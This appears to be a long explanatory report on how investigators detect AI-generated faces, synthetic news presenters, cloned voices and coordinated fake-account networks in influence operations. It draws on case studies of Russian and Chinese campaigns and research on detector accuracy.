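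The researchers had to train this network themselves because Twitter shrinks and compresses uploaded pictures, which made existing detectors less reliable. A common measure of a detector is the chance that it gives a random generated picture a higher score than a random real one; guessing would give 50 percent. For three existing detectors, this chance was 95, 100 and 83 percent on the original files, and 73, 92 and 64 percent after Twitter had processed them. So the team uploaded 10,000 faces from This Person Does Not Exist and 10,000 real portraits to Twitter, downloaded them again and trained the network on these copies. They added pictures from accounts with very large followings, which they presumed to be real.

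With a strict cutoff of 0.99, the network classified 7,723 pictures as generated, or 0.052 percent. The researchers estimated its errors by hand-labeling the 1,000 highest-scoring pictures in a tenth of the sample. They found that about 1.4 percent of the flagged pictures were real and that the network missed about 3 percent of the generated ones. It missed a similar share of the pictures that Yang's team had collected, 39 of 1,420. These figures are probably somewhat optimistic, since the researchers left out 90 pictures that they could not classify. Even so, the network wrongly flagged only about seven pictures per million, compared with thousands for eye position alone.

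Ricker and colleagues criticize the simpler method because, by their calculation, 85.86 percent of the pictures it flags are false alarms. They seem to have added the 54 pictures to the 113 that already include them. The correct figure is 90 to 95 percent, which strengthens their criticism. Their network also flagged 440 pictures that scored above 0.02 on eye position. They inspected these and judged 303 to be definitely or very likely generated. In many cases, a slight zoom had moved the eyes.

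The two prevalence estimates are closer than they look. Ricker's team excluded accounts with Twitter's default picture, which raises the percentage. Of the 7,723 accounts they found, 1,996 had exactly 106 followers, and the researchers traced these to a single spam network created mostly within five days that February. Without that network, the rate would be about 0.038 percent, which is within the range Yang's team found.

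The researchers also found 540 groups of duplicate pictures, with up to 18 profiles sharing a face. A repeated picture is more useful for linking accounts than knowing that a GAN made it.

Neither study could count stolen photographs or faces made by other kinds of generator, and both missed accounts that did not post while the researchers were collecting data. Twitter ended free access to its data in mid-2023, so outsiders could not easily repeat the counts as operators moved to newer tools.

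### Why diffusion portraits have no fixed layout

Even GANs don't have to place the eyes in a fixed position. *Third Time's the Charm?* (2022) showed that StyleGAN3, the 2021 version of StyleGAN, can generate faces in other positions even if all its training portraits were aligned.

Diffusion models never had the pattern of fixed eye positions, because in their more varied training pictures a face may be large or small, off to one side or turned away. The starting noise does not fix where the eyes go, and the written description largely determines the composition. A request for a headshot usually produces a centered face, but the eyes will not fall on the same few pixels each time.

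The other familiar GAN defects have faded too. DFRLab's *The evolving role of AI-generated media in shaping disinformation campaigns* (2025) shows that the image generator Midjourney could draw symmetrical glasses and place the same person convincingly in front of the Eiffel Tower or the pyramids. The remaining errors were in hands, patterned fabric and lettering. One fake American account used a picture with Trump's name misspelled. Many faces also had flawless skin and studio lighting, though the same is true of many real professional headshots.

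DFRLab's more promising clues came from comparing pictures across accounts. Before the COP28 climate summit in 2023, a network on X promoted the summit's president, Sultan Al Jaber of the United Arab Emirates. Several of its profile pictures showed women in front of Emirati landmarks in nearly the same composition, some with the same kind of mug. DFRLab suspected that the operators had reused a prompt. It tested this by asking several generators for a woman of various nationalities "standing in front of a monument", and got similar pictures each time. This makes a shared prompt plausible, but it also means that unrelated people who write similar prompts could get similar portraits.

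Lookalikes on different accounts are stronger evidence. In a campaign that Meta and OpenAI attributed to STOIC, an Israeli marketing firm, what appeared to be the same man turned up on several accounts with small differences in his face and surroundings. Midjourney produces four pictures at a time, so DFRLab suggests that if analysts find only two or three versions of a character, the others may be on undiscovered accounts. Investigators can search for those accounts, although the operator may have discarded the remaining pictures.

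### Detectors, new generators and compressed files

Software can look for traces too faint for people to see. Developers usually train a detector on labeled real and generated pictures, and it often does very well on more pictures from the same sources. But profile pictures found online may come from a generator that the developers did not include, and a platform has usually resized or compressed them.

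Dell'Anna, Montibeller and Boato (2025), in *TrueFake*, tested for both problems. They trained six detectors on faces from StyleGAN2, pictures from the diffusion model Stable Diffusion XL, and real photographs. They then tested the detectors on images from other generators and on pictures they had posted to Facebook, X and Telegram and downloaded again. The table gives the results for five detectors on faces, in percent. None of the five was trained on StyleGAN3 images.

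| Detector | StyleGAN2 faces caught: original / after Facebook | StyleGAN3 faces caught: original / after Facebook | Real faces wrongly flagged: original / after Facebook |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPR | 100 / 0 | 2 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| P2G | 93 / 2 | 82 / 1 | 1 / 0 |
| R50-ND | 100 / 85 | 0 / 46 | 0 / 4 |
| MISLNet | 100 / 72 | 0 / 78 | 1 / 59 |
| CLIP-D | 94 / 80 | 96 / 96 | 5 / 21 |

NPR relies on relationships between neighboring pixels, which Facebook's compression destroys. MISLNet appeared to improve at detecting StyleGAN3 faces after the upload, but only because it began to label most faces as generated, including 59 percent of the real ones. CLIP-D, which builds on a network already trained on a very large collection of ordinary pictures, handled both problems best, but it still flagged a fifth of the real faces that had passed through Facebook.

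The traces of diffusion models are fragile for a related reason. Many of these models work on a compressed picture, which a decoder then expands into pixels. If an analyst compresses and expands such a picture again with the same software, it hardly changes, while a real photograph changes more. *Déjà VAE* (Pandey, 2026) tested this on several versions of Stable Diffusion. With the exact decoder that had produced the pictures, the method caught 94 to 100 percent of them at a setting that wrongly flags 5 percent of real photographs. With a nearly identical decoder, it caught 7 to 42 percent. Outside investigators usually have no copy of a commercial generator's decoder. Pandey also trained detectors to recognize the trace, but these lost 19 to 27 percentage points after a mild blur, or after the picture was resized and saved again. Twitter did much the same to every profile picture that Ricker's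 team uploaded through its website.

Some detectors hold up better when pictures are compressed or resized. *Learning Continuous Source Responses For Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026) compares five detectors by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of generated pictures caught and the share of real ones accepted. Under heavy compression, four existing detectors lost between 9 and 17 percentage points. CuRe, the method the study proposes, fell only from 92.8 to 90.4 percent, and resizing barely affected it. CuRe's developers ran this comparison themselves, on a standard collection of test images.

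Such collections can be misleading. One widely used set, Chameleon, is supposed to represent pictures found online. Pandey noticed that every real photograph in it is exactly 500 pixels wide, while only one of its 11,170 generated images is, so a program could get an almost perfect score by checking only the width.

*WildAIGC-Bench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used news stories and fact-checks to find 600 generated or AI-edited pictures that had circulated online, and added 638 real photographs of similar subjects. Ten conventional detectors caught 28 percent of the generated pictures on average and wrongly flagged 12 percent of the real ones. One of them had averaged 95 percent balanced accuracy on eight older collections but scored 61 percent here. Eight general-purpose AI models did better, catching 52 percent on average with 6 percent false alarms. The best, Gemini-3.8-Flash, caught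 60 percent and wrongly flagged 1.6 percent.

These were mostly news scenes, and some contained only a small edit, so the rates for portraits may well differ. But the rates show that current detectors are far from able to search a whole platform. If Gemini made errors at the same rate on a million accounts, 440 of them with generated faces, it would find about 260 of the 440 and wrongly flag more than 15,000 other accounts.

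### How well people recognize generated faces

People judge portraits fairly well under good conditions. In *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) analyzed the answers of 1,667 adults who each judged whether 20 portraits were real. Half were photographs from FFHQ, and the other half were versions of such photographs made by ChatGPT-4o and Google's Imagen 3 in July 2025. The participants were right 85 percent of the time. Accuracy fell with age, from 88.5 percent for people in their twenties to 65.9 percent for those in their sixties. Participants recognized 80.4 percent of the ChatGPT pictures and 88.9 percent of the Imagen pictures.

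The participants were volunteers who knew that some faces were fake, and they could take as long as they liked. A person scrolling past a small profile picture has none of these advantages. In an experiment that Ricker and his colleagues cite, people labeling whole profiles as real or fake in a Twitter-like setting were right 48.9 percent of the time, about the same as guessing. Conditions also matter for other subjects. In *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images*, a study with 50,444 participants, Kamali, Chatzimparmpas and Nakamura (2025) found that accuracy depended on the complexity of the scene, the kind of flaw, the viewing time and whether people had curated the generated images. Curation matters for fake personas because operators can choose which picture to use.

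Some of the usual advice may no longer help. Kim's team asked participants which of nine visual clues they had used. Only skin texture was associated with higher accuracy. People who reported relying on the eyes or on garbled text did slightly worse than others.

The same team gave the portraits to 19 AI models. None of those available in June 2026 clearly beat adults in their twenties. In July, OpenAI's gpt-5.6-sol scored 92.8 percent and mistook only one of 66 real photographs for a generated one. Anthropic's claude-fable-5 recognized all 132 generated faces but also labeled 15 of the 66 real ones as generated. Both models were tested on a clean set of pictures, and the two generators used were already a year old. The models may also have seen some of the photographs in training.

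Investigators should be wary of the reasons models give for their verdicts. The models generally called a face too smooth whenever they judged it to be generated, whether or not it was, so this explanation mostly repeats the verdict and adds little evidence. The verdicts were also not very stable, and about a quarter of them changed at least once across six runs in which the researchers varied the four labeled examples shown at the start.

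### Signed records, watermarks and visible marks

An investigator can check whether a picture's maker labeled it, instead of inferring its origin from the pixels. C2PA, a standard named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, defines a signed record that travels with an image file. The program or camera that creates the file records how the image was made, for example by a generative model. It then computes a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the image, and signs the record with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature without the secret key.

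A valid record signed by an AI company is strong evidence that the company's software produced the file, but it does not normally identify the person who opened the social media account. A valid record from a camera shows that the camera took the picture, although someone may have pointed it at a screen.

The record is easy to lose because it is only attached to the picture. A screenshot leaves it out, and many websites remove it from uploaded pictures. An invisible watermark avoids this problem because it is in the pixels. SynthID, which Google builds into its image generators, changes the pixels in a pattern that a matching detector can find. The pattern can survive ordinary compression and resizing, though heavy editing may destroy it.

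A SynthID watermark is good evidence that a tool using the system created or altered the picture, but it doesn't show that the person in it is invented. Yu and colleagues collected one case in which a post shared a picture of someone arriving at a hospital and disclosed that AI had enhanced it. Fact-checkers reported finding a watermark in the picture. A real nurse who has her portrait retouched with such a tool could also end up with a watermarked picture.

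People can spot visible marks without special software. DFRLab pointed out that fake Facebook accounts promoting a pro-Russian party in Moldova used portraits with the mark of OpenAI's DALL-E 2 still in the bottom right corner. Careless operators leave such marks in place, but anyone can crop one out or paste one onto a real photograph to discredit it. AI models that judge pictures also rely on these marks. For 12 posts in Yu's study, cropping removed both a generation mark and the text of the claim, and the share that general-purpose models recognized as fake fell by 45 percentage points on average.

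A picture without a label could still be generated. The operator may have used an open-weight model that adds no label, or the platform may have removed it. Most real photographs have no label either. If 50 of 100 suspicious accounts used generated faces, and half of those faces still carried a label, 25 of the 75 unlabeled pictures would be generated, or one in three. If the operators had chosen tools that add no label, all 50 generated faces would be among the unlabeled pictures. Even a valid camera record would not clear an account, because an operator can photograph a real person and use the picture under an invented name.

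## What exposed synthetic presenters and cloned voices?

In late 2022, accounts belonging to the pro-Chinese operation Spamouflage began posting bulletins from a news channel called Wolf News. A man and a woman presented them in English. One bulletin attacked the US government's response to gun violence, and the other appealed for cooperation between China and the United States. Analysts at Graphika, which had followed Spamouflage since 2019, first assumed that the operators had hired actors. An unconnected operation in Pakistan had similarly paid commercial script readers to narrate fake news reports. Graphika's *Deepfake It Till You Make It*, published in February 2023, describes how the analysts learned that the presenters were synthetic.

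### How Graphika identified the presenters

The analysts ran a reverse image search on the two faces and found the same man and woman in marketing videos in English, Arabic, Romanian and Spanish that had nothing to do with China. In an advertisement for freight brokers, the man said, "Hello, my name is Mr. Cruise. And I'm an avatar." All the videos came from Synthesia, a British company whose software generates footage of a presenter reading a customer's script. Its website listed the pair as stock avatars named "Anna" and "Jason". Subscriptions started at $30 a month, and a video took minutes to make.

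The analysts could identify the avatar from earlier copies online, without finding a defect in the footage. A stock avatar, unlike a newly generated portrait, has many such copies because the vendor offers the same faces to all its customers.

For the same reason, the match identified the tool but not the user. An investigator who linked every video featuring Jason would have put the freight brokers and Spamouflage in one network. Graphika connected Wolf News to Spamouflage because accounts it was already tracking had posted the bulletins. The bulletins also had the operation's usual mix of stock images, borrowed news footage and robotic voiceovers. Graphika had made the connection before anyone knew that the presenters were synthetic.

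Synthesia could go further because it had customer records. Its chief executive, Victor Riparbelli, said the company had banned the subscribers behind Wolf News, according to Popular Science's *This fictitious news show is entirely produced by AI and deepfakes*. Synthesia already prohibited political content and had four people looking for violations, but propaganda written as a bland corporate script is harder to spot than hate speech. A company only has to find an account to ban it, and may not learn who opened it if that person gave a false name.

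Neither bulletin received more than 300 views, and the scripts were full of grammatical errors. Graphika's later review, *Cheap Tricks*, found that AI had made such campaigns faster and larger, but that their quality remained low.

### The same avatars in Burkina Faso

In January 2023 a specialist in African geopolitics found videos of supposed Americans supporting Ibrahim Traoré, the military leader who had seized power in Burkina Faso the year before. The Record's *Deepfake news anchors spread Chinese propaganda on social media* reported that Synthesia had confirmed its technology was used to produce pro-military videos there.

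The vendor's statement established how the videos were made but not who had ordered them, and Graphika could describe the people responsible only as "unidentified actors". They had used the same tools as Spamouflage within weeks of the Wolf News discovery, but those tools were available to anyone with a subscription.

Synthesia modeled its avatars on human actors, so a real person has Anna's face. She could truthfully deny reading the Wolf News script, but her denial would not expose an impersonation, because nobody had claimed that she was the presenter.

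### Real people with cloned voices

Someone impersonated in a fake recording can deny that it is real. Operation Overload, a Russia-aligned campaign also known as Matryoshka, makes many such recordings. Its operators often take real footage of someone speaking and add a cloned voice, generated speech that imitates a particular person.

In *Stolen voices* (2025), the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD) reviewed 135 of the campaign's posts on X from the first three months of that year. The posts misused the logos of 81 organizations or the voices of people connected with them. About 40 percent of the videos combined what appeared to be real footage with generated audio. The operators cloned academics' voices about four times as often as those of people from any other sector. ISD suggests that they chose academics because viewers trust a professor's authority but don't know what that professor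 sounds like.

The victim or an employer can still expose such a fake. In November 2024 the University of Bristol reportedly verified that a video of the historian Ronald Hutton was AI-manipulated, according to the AI Incident Database. But each denial covers only one recording. CheckFirst's *Operation Overload* reports that the campaign used the identities of more than 180 people and institutions after September 2024. Reader Supported News' *A Pro-Russia Disinformation Campaign Is Using Free AI Tools* reports that the campaign's output rose from 230 items in the year to June 2024 to 587 in the eight months to May 2025. That is nearly four times as many per month. The operators also tag fact-checkers in their posts, apparently to waste their time.

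The way the videos spread was easier to recognize across the whole campaign. ISD found that each post's likes and shares had all arrived within a single minute, shortly after it went online. This is strong evidence of automation but weaker evidence of who was responsible, since the same apparent bot network also promoted cryptocurrency and pro-China posts and may have been for hire. Only one post in the sample attracted a large real audience, a false report that the US aid agency USAID had paid celebrities to visit Ukraine. It got more than 4.2 million views after a well-known conspiracy account shared it.

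By September 2026 the campaign was cloning voices that many Americans would recognize. *Russia Shifts Its Matryoshka Network Toward the U.S. Midterms* (Lautman, 2026) describes 16 videos in which Sarah Jessica Parker, Julia Roberts and other celebrities appear to tell people not to vote for Democrats. The operators used real footage, changed the audio and added CNN's logo. Antibot4Navalny, a group that tracks Russian bot accounts, noticed the videos first, and Darren Linvill's team at Clemson University analyzed them.

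The operators then faked clips of Brandy Zadrozny, a reporter who had exposed the campaign, retracting her reporting. Shalev (2026), in *Russian Operatives Clone Sarah Jessica Parker to Stop Democrats Voting*, takes this as a sign that the operators expect to be caught and do not mind. The clips also suggest that operators can forge denials, so viewers can't rely on one without checking that it comes from a channel the person controls.

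### Witnesses who do not exist

Storm-1516, another Russian operation, often builds its stories around supposed whistleblowers. VIGINUM, the French state agency that monitors foreign interference online, studied 77 campaigns the operation ran between August 2023 and March 2025. SGDSN, the French government's secretariat for defense and national security, published the study.

VIGINUM estimates that in more than half of these campaigns, the operators recruited people to read a voiceover, play a whistleblower or act in a staged scene. Since at least February 2024, the operators have also used AI-generated voices and faces, so a supposed whistleblower no longer has to hide his face.

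Investigators can identify hired actors and use their repeat appearances to connect campaigns, but they can do neither with a generated witness who appears only once. In September 2023 a woman posed as an employee of the Cartier store in New York, where Ukraine's first lady had supposedly spent more than $1 million. Fact-checkers identified the woman as a student who had apparently lived in St. Petersburg. One French-speaking man appeared in three campaigns, twice in Paris and once in the ski resort of Courchevel, which connects those campaigns.

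A story about an invented person can include events that others can check. In August 2023 a supposed journalist named Mohammed Al-Alawi reported that President Zelensky's mother-in-law had bought a $5 million property on the Egyptian coast. In December a man claiming to be his brother accused Ukrainian intelligence of murdering him. Egyptian newspapers, which the operators had probably paid, published the story, and Egypt's Interior Ministry denied it. There was no real Al-Alawi to refute the story, but the ministry could check whether the murder had happened in Egypt.

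Another invented journalist, "Jules Vincent", claimed to cover the environment. His X account dated from 2018 but did not start posting on the subject until November 15, 2023. Twelve days later, Vincent published a video about an alleged plan by Zelensky and the financier George Soros to bury toxic waste in Ukraine. His French was sometimes faulty, he thanked a pro-Russian account for sharing the video, and he gradually stopped posting in December. Several media outlets confirmed that he did not exist.

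Accounts like Vincent's are disposable, and VIGINUM found them in 45 of the 77 campaigns. The operators used three such YouTube accounts within eleven days in September 2023, and all three were created on September 30, 2022. VIGINUM infers that the operators probably bought them from one supplier. Investigators can find a shared creation date even when the witness looks convincing, but it may not link the accounts to one operator, because a supplier may sell to several unrelated customers.

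### When the witness is a real person

In October 2024, Storm-1516 used a real man's identity in a video on X. The speaker, who gave his name as Matthew Metro, falsely accused Tim Walz, the Democratic candidate for vice president, of sexually assaulting him in 1997, when Metro was a student. A Matthew Metro had attended the school, which made the accusation look better supported than one from an invented witness but also meant that reporters could find him. Several outlets concluded that someone had used his likeness to generate the video, and VIGINUM thinks the operators may have collected photographs from his social media accounts.

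In early 2026, the operators put the name and photograph of a reporter named Cousin on a false story connecting President Macron with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. *How France learned to fight Russian disinformation* reports that they had first published 91 fake articles under his name to make him look established on the falsified news site. Cousin suspected that someone had stolen his identity, and the site went offline later the same day, after more than a million views. He could disown the article but could not tell who had written it. VIGINUM attributed the story to Storm-1516. An account that the operation favors for French-speaking audiences was the first to repost it, and accounts that VIGINUM believes were paid then spread it further.

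Analysis of the recording itself was important in only a few cases, including that of three audio files from August 2024. The files supposedly contained a phone call between Barack Obama and his former adviser David Axelrod about an assassination attempt on Donald Trump. VIGINUM and several fact-checking teams judged that the voices were probably AI-generated. The website that published the files was also evidence, because it belonged to CopyCop, a network of fake news sites whose operators take part in Storm-1516.

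No vendor can end this operation by closing an account, as Synthesia did with Wolf News. The *Washington Post* reported in October 2024, citing documents from a European intelligence service, that Russian military intelligence had helped one of the operators obtain a server for generating text and deepfakes. The operation was still active in August 2026, when it used deepfakes and manipulated voices against the French presidential hopeful Raphaël Glucksmann, according to the OECD's *AI-Driven Russian Disinformation Campaign Targets French Presidential Candidate* (2026).

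### An invented person with real footage

A case from Cyprus shows why a recording and the person who publishes it need separate checks. In January 2026, an X account in the name of "Emily Thompson" posted a covertly recorded video about alleged irregularities in the financing of President Nikos Christodoulides's 2023 campaign. Cypriot broadcasters and news sites picked it up within hours. Fact Check Cyprus examined the segments showing three Cypriot public figures and found no sign of AI manipulation, according to EDMO's *Cyprus*.

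The team then investigated Thompson and concluded that someone had invented her and built up the persona over several years. Websites carrying her name showed an apparently AI-generated portrait, according to MedDMO (2026), the regional fact-checking network behind the investigation. Even a perfect video detector would have missed the deception about the footage's source, because the footage was edited but apparently not synthetic. The false identity does not show that the allegations were false.

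Some invented people appear repeatedly on video, as influencers do. The best-documented are the supposed analysts and journalists of the International Burke Institute. Investigators could compare their appearances, but the strongest evidence of a Russian origin was in the operators' prompts, and it did not identify a sponsor.

### Can software recognize a cloned voice?

Detection software would be most useful for recordings that nobody is able to deny. In *ML-ITW*, Li, Xue and colleagues (2026) tested 11 audio detectors on 28 hours of speech in 14 languages from seven social media platforms. The recordings featured 180 public figures, and about a quarter of the clips were fake.

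The researchers compared the detectors by equal error rate, which is the error rate when a detector's threshold for calling a clip fake is set so that it mislabels the same share of real and fake clips. Guessing gives 50 percent. Nine of the 11 detectors had rates below 8 percent on a standard laboratory collection, but all 11 had rates between 40 and 50 percent on the social media clips. One detector's rate rose from 0.15 to 49.4 percent.

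The researchers trained that same detector on each of eight datasets in turn, but even the best one only lowered its error rate on the social media clips to 28 percent.

Results also varied by language, and the order of difficulty differed between detectors. The table gives equal error rates in percent for three detectors.

| Language | AASIST | ML_SSLFG | ALLM4ADD |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 34 | 45 | 46 |
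| French | 16 | 80 | 43 |
| Russian | 9 | 34 | 47 |
| Hebrew | 45 | 1 | 44 |
| Ukrainian | 54 | 59 | 50 |

A rate of 80 percent is much worse than guessing. The detector labeled most of the real French speech as fake and most of the fake speech as real. The best and worst figures may be partly due to chance, because the collection has few clips in some languages. Still, none of the three detectors did better than guessing on the Ukrainian clips, so a fact-checker in Kyiv could not assume that a tool with better results in English would work in Ukrainian.

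Compression is one cause of detection errors. Platforms and phone networks use codecs, programs that shrink a recording by discarding detail that listeners hardly notice. Detectors trained on clean audio rely on some of that detail. *Which Acoustic Features Survive Compression?* (2026) examines a cue that survives compression better, the lowest resonance of the speaker's vocal tract. A model based on this cue had a nearly constant error rate under seven phone and codec conditions. The model is not accurate enough to serve as a detector by itself, so the study presents it as a way to explain a verdict in court or in a fraud investigation.

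Newer codecs use a neural network to rebuild the sound, which leaves traces similar to those of synthetic speech. Some developers train detectors using speech passed through these codecs as examples of fakes. *Exposing and Mitigating Neural Codec Vulnerabilities in Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) found that these detectors were the most fragile when people used the codecs for ordinary compression. The detectors had learned to treat codec traces as evidence of forgery, but a genuine voice message can contain the same traces.

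Short clips give a detector less speech to examine. Clips in Li and colleagues' collection averaged about four seconds, and the detectors took a fixed input of roughly that length, so the software cut longer clips and repeated shorter ones. The study did not vary clip length separately from other factors, so it cannot show how many of the errors came from short clips.

Commercial tools do better. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested them on media that users of social platforms and a detection website had flagged as suspicious in 2024. The best audio tool was right 89 percent of the time. That figure is probably too high, because when the researchers could not trace a recording, they labeled it fake only if it had audible flaws and at least two commercial detectors had called it fake. Open-source detectors that the team had retrained on part of the collection were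 about 7 percent less accurate on languages other than English and 18 percent less accurate on clips with background music. Music, which anyone can add to a clip, mainly made them miss fakes.

### Can software recognize a synthetic presenter?

*Fit for Purpose?* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested detectors on 173 political videos that had circulated on social media, mainly in the United States. Three-quarters were shorter than a minute, and most had low resolution. The best commercial tool was right 78 percent of the time. The best detector from a university or government gave a random fake a higher score than a random real video 74 percent of the time. Commercial tools generally did better than university and government detectors.

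Text and graphics on social media videos also make deepfakes harder to detect. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *Why Does Deepfake Detection Fail in the Real World?* that one detector's accuracy fell from 99 percent on laboratory videos to 69 percent on clips from platforms such as TikTok and YouTube. When they added common overlays to laboratory videos, another detector's accuracy fell from 89 percent to 60 percent with a semi-transparent logo or text, and to 50 percent with subtitles. The CNN logo that Operation Overload put on its celebrity videos may therefore have made them harder for software to assess as well as more convincing to viewers.

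Overload's method causes a different problem for tools that examine only faces. If the operators replace only the sound, such a tool can correctly judge the face to be real even though the video is false. Segna, Tschesche and Rohrbach (2026) found in *BabelFake* that the reverse combination is also difficult, with detectors doing substantially worse on altered faces when the original audio was still in place.

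*CivicBench* (2026) is a test collection of generated political clips and real footage of public events that focuses on presenters who belong to no real person. Published detectors, run at the thresholds their developers had set for normal use, wrongly flagged between 10.6 and 37 percent of the real clips. If a presenter has no known name or employer, a newsroom may have nobody to contact who could correct a false alarm.

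## Which patterns of behavior show that separate personas belong together?

Most influence operations need their personas to act together, for example by praising the same candidate or promoting the same website. This joint activity can expose them even if every face, voice and sentence seems real. Researchers call the search for it coordination detection. *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media* (Pacheco, Hui and colleagues, 2021) sets out the general method that much later work follows, which assumes that people who act independently rarely behave almost identically.

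### From posts to clusters

An analyst first chooses a type of trace to compare, such as the links accounts share, the posts they repost, their wording, their pictures or their posting times. She lists which accounts left which traces and calculates a similarity score for every pair of accounts. She connects two accounts only if their score is unusually high, then examines the resulting clusters by hand.

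Pacheco and colleagues looked for five signs that Twitter accounts belonged together: using the same username at different times, posting the same pictures, reposting the same tweets, acting at the same moments, and using the same hashtags in the same order. They reasoned that operators who reword a message may still attach the same sequence of hashtags, because hashtags help the message reach its audience.

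### A worked example with three accounts

Two accounts that share a front-page story have little in common, while two that share an article almost nobody has seen may have a lot. A weighting called TF-IDF, borrowed from text search, accounts for this difference. The weight of link u for account a is

w(a, u) = f(a, u) × ln(N / n(u))

Here f(a, u) is the number of times the account shared the link, N is the number of accounts in the collection, and n(u) is the number of accounts that shared the link. A link that every account shared gets a weight of zero, since ln(1) = 0.

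Each account now has a list of weights, one per link. The cosine similarity of accounts a and b compares their lists:

s(a, b) = Σ w(a, u) w(b, u) / (√Σ w(a, u)² × √Σ w(b, u)²)

The sums run over all links. The score is 0 if the accounts share no weighted links and 1 if their weights are in the same proportions.

Suppose a collection contains 1,000 accounts, and three of them, A, B and C, shared these links:

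| Link | Accounts sharing it | ln(N / n) | Shares by A | Shares by B | Shares by C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Story in a national newspaper | 500 | 0.69 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Article on an obscure new website | 4 | 5.52 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Football club's page | 20 | 3.91 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

With plain counts instead of weights, A would be most similar to C, with a score of 0.90, compared with 0.71 for A and B. With the weights, A is most similar to B. The weighted lists are (2.08, 5.52, 0) for A, (0.69, 11.04, 0) for B and (2.08, 0, 3.91) for C. The similarity of A and B is 62.4 / (5.90 × 11.06), or 0.96. For A and C it is 4.32 / (5.90 × 4.43), or 0.17, and for B and C it is 0.03.

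If the analyst keeps only scores above 0.9, she connects A with B and leaves C out. She would then look at the other two accounts that shared the obscure article and consider innocent explanations, since A and B could be the website's founder and her husband.

### One trace rarely covers a whole operation

*Unmasking the Web of Deceit* (Luceri, Pantè and colleagues, 2023) tested the method on operations in Twitter's archive from six countries or pairs of countries, along with ordinary accounts that had used the same hashtags. Earlier studies had set strict cutoffs, such as keeping only the top 0.5 percent of similarity scores. These cutoffs scored between 47 and 61 percent, depending on the trace, on a scale where guessing gives 50 percent and perfect separation gives 100. Even cutoffs chosen with knowledge of the right answers reached only 52 to 72 percent.

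One reason is that accounts in the same operation do different jobs. The table shows the percentage of each country's operation accounts that appeared in the network built from each trace.

| Country | Fast reposts | Same reposts | Same links | Same hashtag sequence | Similar text | Any of the five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 12 | 58 | 77 | 17 | 32 | 84 |
| Cuba | 71 | 94 | 44 | 82 | 73 | 97 |
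| Egypt and UAE | 11 | 76 | 89 | 70 | 81 | 96 |
| Iran | 22 | 62 | 61 | 25 | 64 | 87 |
| Russia | 34 | 59 | 94 | 60 | 90 | 97 |
| Venezuela | 61 | 85 | 91 | 38 | 77 | 96 |

Luceri and colleagues got better results by connecting two accounts if any of the five traces linked them. They then looked for accounts with many well-connected neighbors instead of accounts with one very strong tie. This raised the average score to 83 percent. A program trained on labeled accounts did better still. When all the operations were mixed together, 95 percent of the accounts it flagged belonged to an operation, and it found 70 percent of the operation accounts.

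These results probably overstate how well the method works, because an account with more tweets has more chances to resemble another. The archive holds every tweet by the operation accounts, but the researchers collected at most 100 from each ordinary account. The Chinese accounts averaged about 2,700 tweets, and the ordinary accounts compared with them averaged 46.

Analysts can also require a combination of matching actions, such as posting the same link with the same hashtag. The survey *Detection and Characterization of Coordinated Online Behavior* (2024) points out that such combinations are less likely to arise by chance.

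### How much similarity would chance produce?

*Statistical Detectability of Coordination* (Iannucci, Matakos and Kivelä, 2026) tests whether two accounts acted closer together in time than chance would explain. For every item that both accounts acted on, such as a post or a hashtag, the method measures how soon one account followed the other. It then redraws the timestamps at random 100 times and counts how often the gap is at least as short as the observed one. This gives a p-value, the probability of such a short gap if the two accounts were acting independently.

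Whether two accounts look coordinated depends on which patterns are kept in the randomized data used for comparison. If the randomization keeps only the period in which each account was active, two accounts that both post at lunchtime look slightly suspicious. If it instead keeps the rise and fall of attention to each item, people who react to the same viral post don't look suspicious. The second method wrongly flags fewer real users but misses more operations.

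The researchers tested the method on 26 labeled operations and seven kinds of action. They measured success by F1, which is 1 if a method finds all of an operation's accounts and no others, and falls toward 0 as it misses accounts or flags wrong ones. The best median F1 was 0.62, from looking for accounts that reposted the same posts. The best of 20 earlier methods reached 0.39 on the same operations. However, the researchers gave the new method the number of operation accounts to look for, which an investigator wouldn't know.

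Dense clusters of accounts can be misleading evidence of an influence operation, though many studies treat them as a sign of coordination. The researchers found clusters denser than chance would produce in almost all the networks, including those where the cluster contained few of the operation's accounts. When they pooled all seven kinds of action, typically only 4 to 22 percent of the accounts in the cluster belonged to the operation.

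Small operations are hard to find because the evidence linking their accounts must be stronger. Iannucci and colleagues give each pair of accounts a score of −ln(p) − 1, where p is the pair's p-value. The score averages zero for independent accounts. One of their fast tests finds a group of k accounts among n only if the average score within the group exceeds √n / (k − 1). Among 10,000 accounts, a group of 101 needs an average score of 1, which corresponds to a p-value of about 0.14 for each pair. A group of 11 needs an average of 10, or a p-value of about 0.00002. The formula assumes that pairs are independent, which isn't true of real accounts, but it helps explain why a tip matters so much for finding a network like Peace Data, which had 13 Facebook accounts.

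### Activists, fans and breaking news

Real campaigners and fans also coordinate their posts. *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior and Information Spreading on Twitter*, first published in 2022, notes that activists can coordinate authentically and that someone with a single fake account is inauthentic without coordinating with anyone. Researchers were by then good at finding coordination but had made little progress in telling authentic coordination from inauthentic.

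*Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (2026) describes how users can independently converge on similar behavior. *TeleTwin* (Antonakaki and Ioannidis, 2026) shows that news events have this effect, using more than a million messages from 195 public Telegram channels. On June 13, 2025, the first day of the war between Iran and Israel, the channels posted ten times as many messages about the region's conflicts as on a typical day that summer. Quick forwarding was also normal, with roughly a tenth of forwards between these channels coming within about two minutes of the original post.

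Patterns of behavior that seem to link personas have misled researchers. Luceri and colleagues thought their clusters of accounts hinted at cooperation between states. Iannucci and colleagues recount that Pantè, who co-led that study, later compared the accounts with ordinary users and found no statistical evidence of such cooperation.

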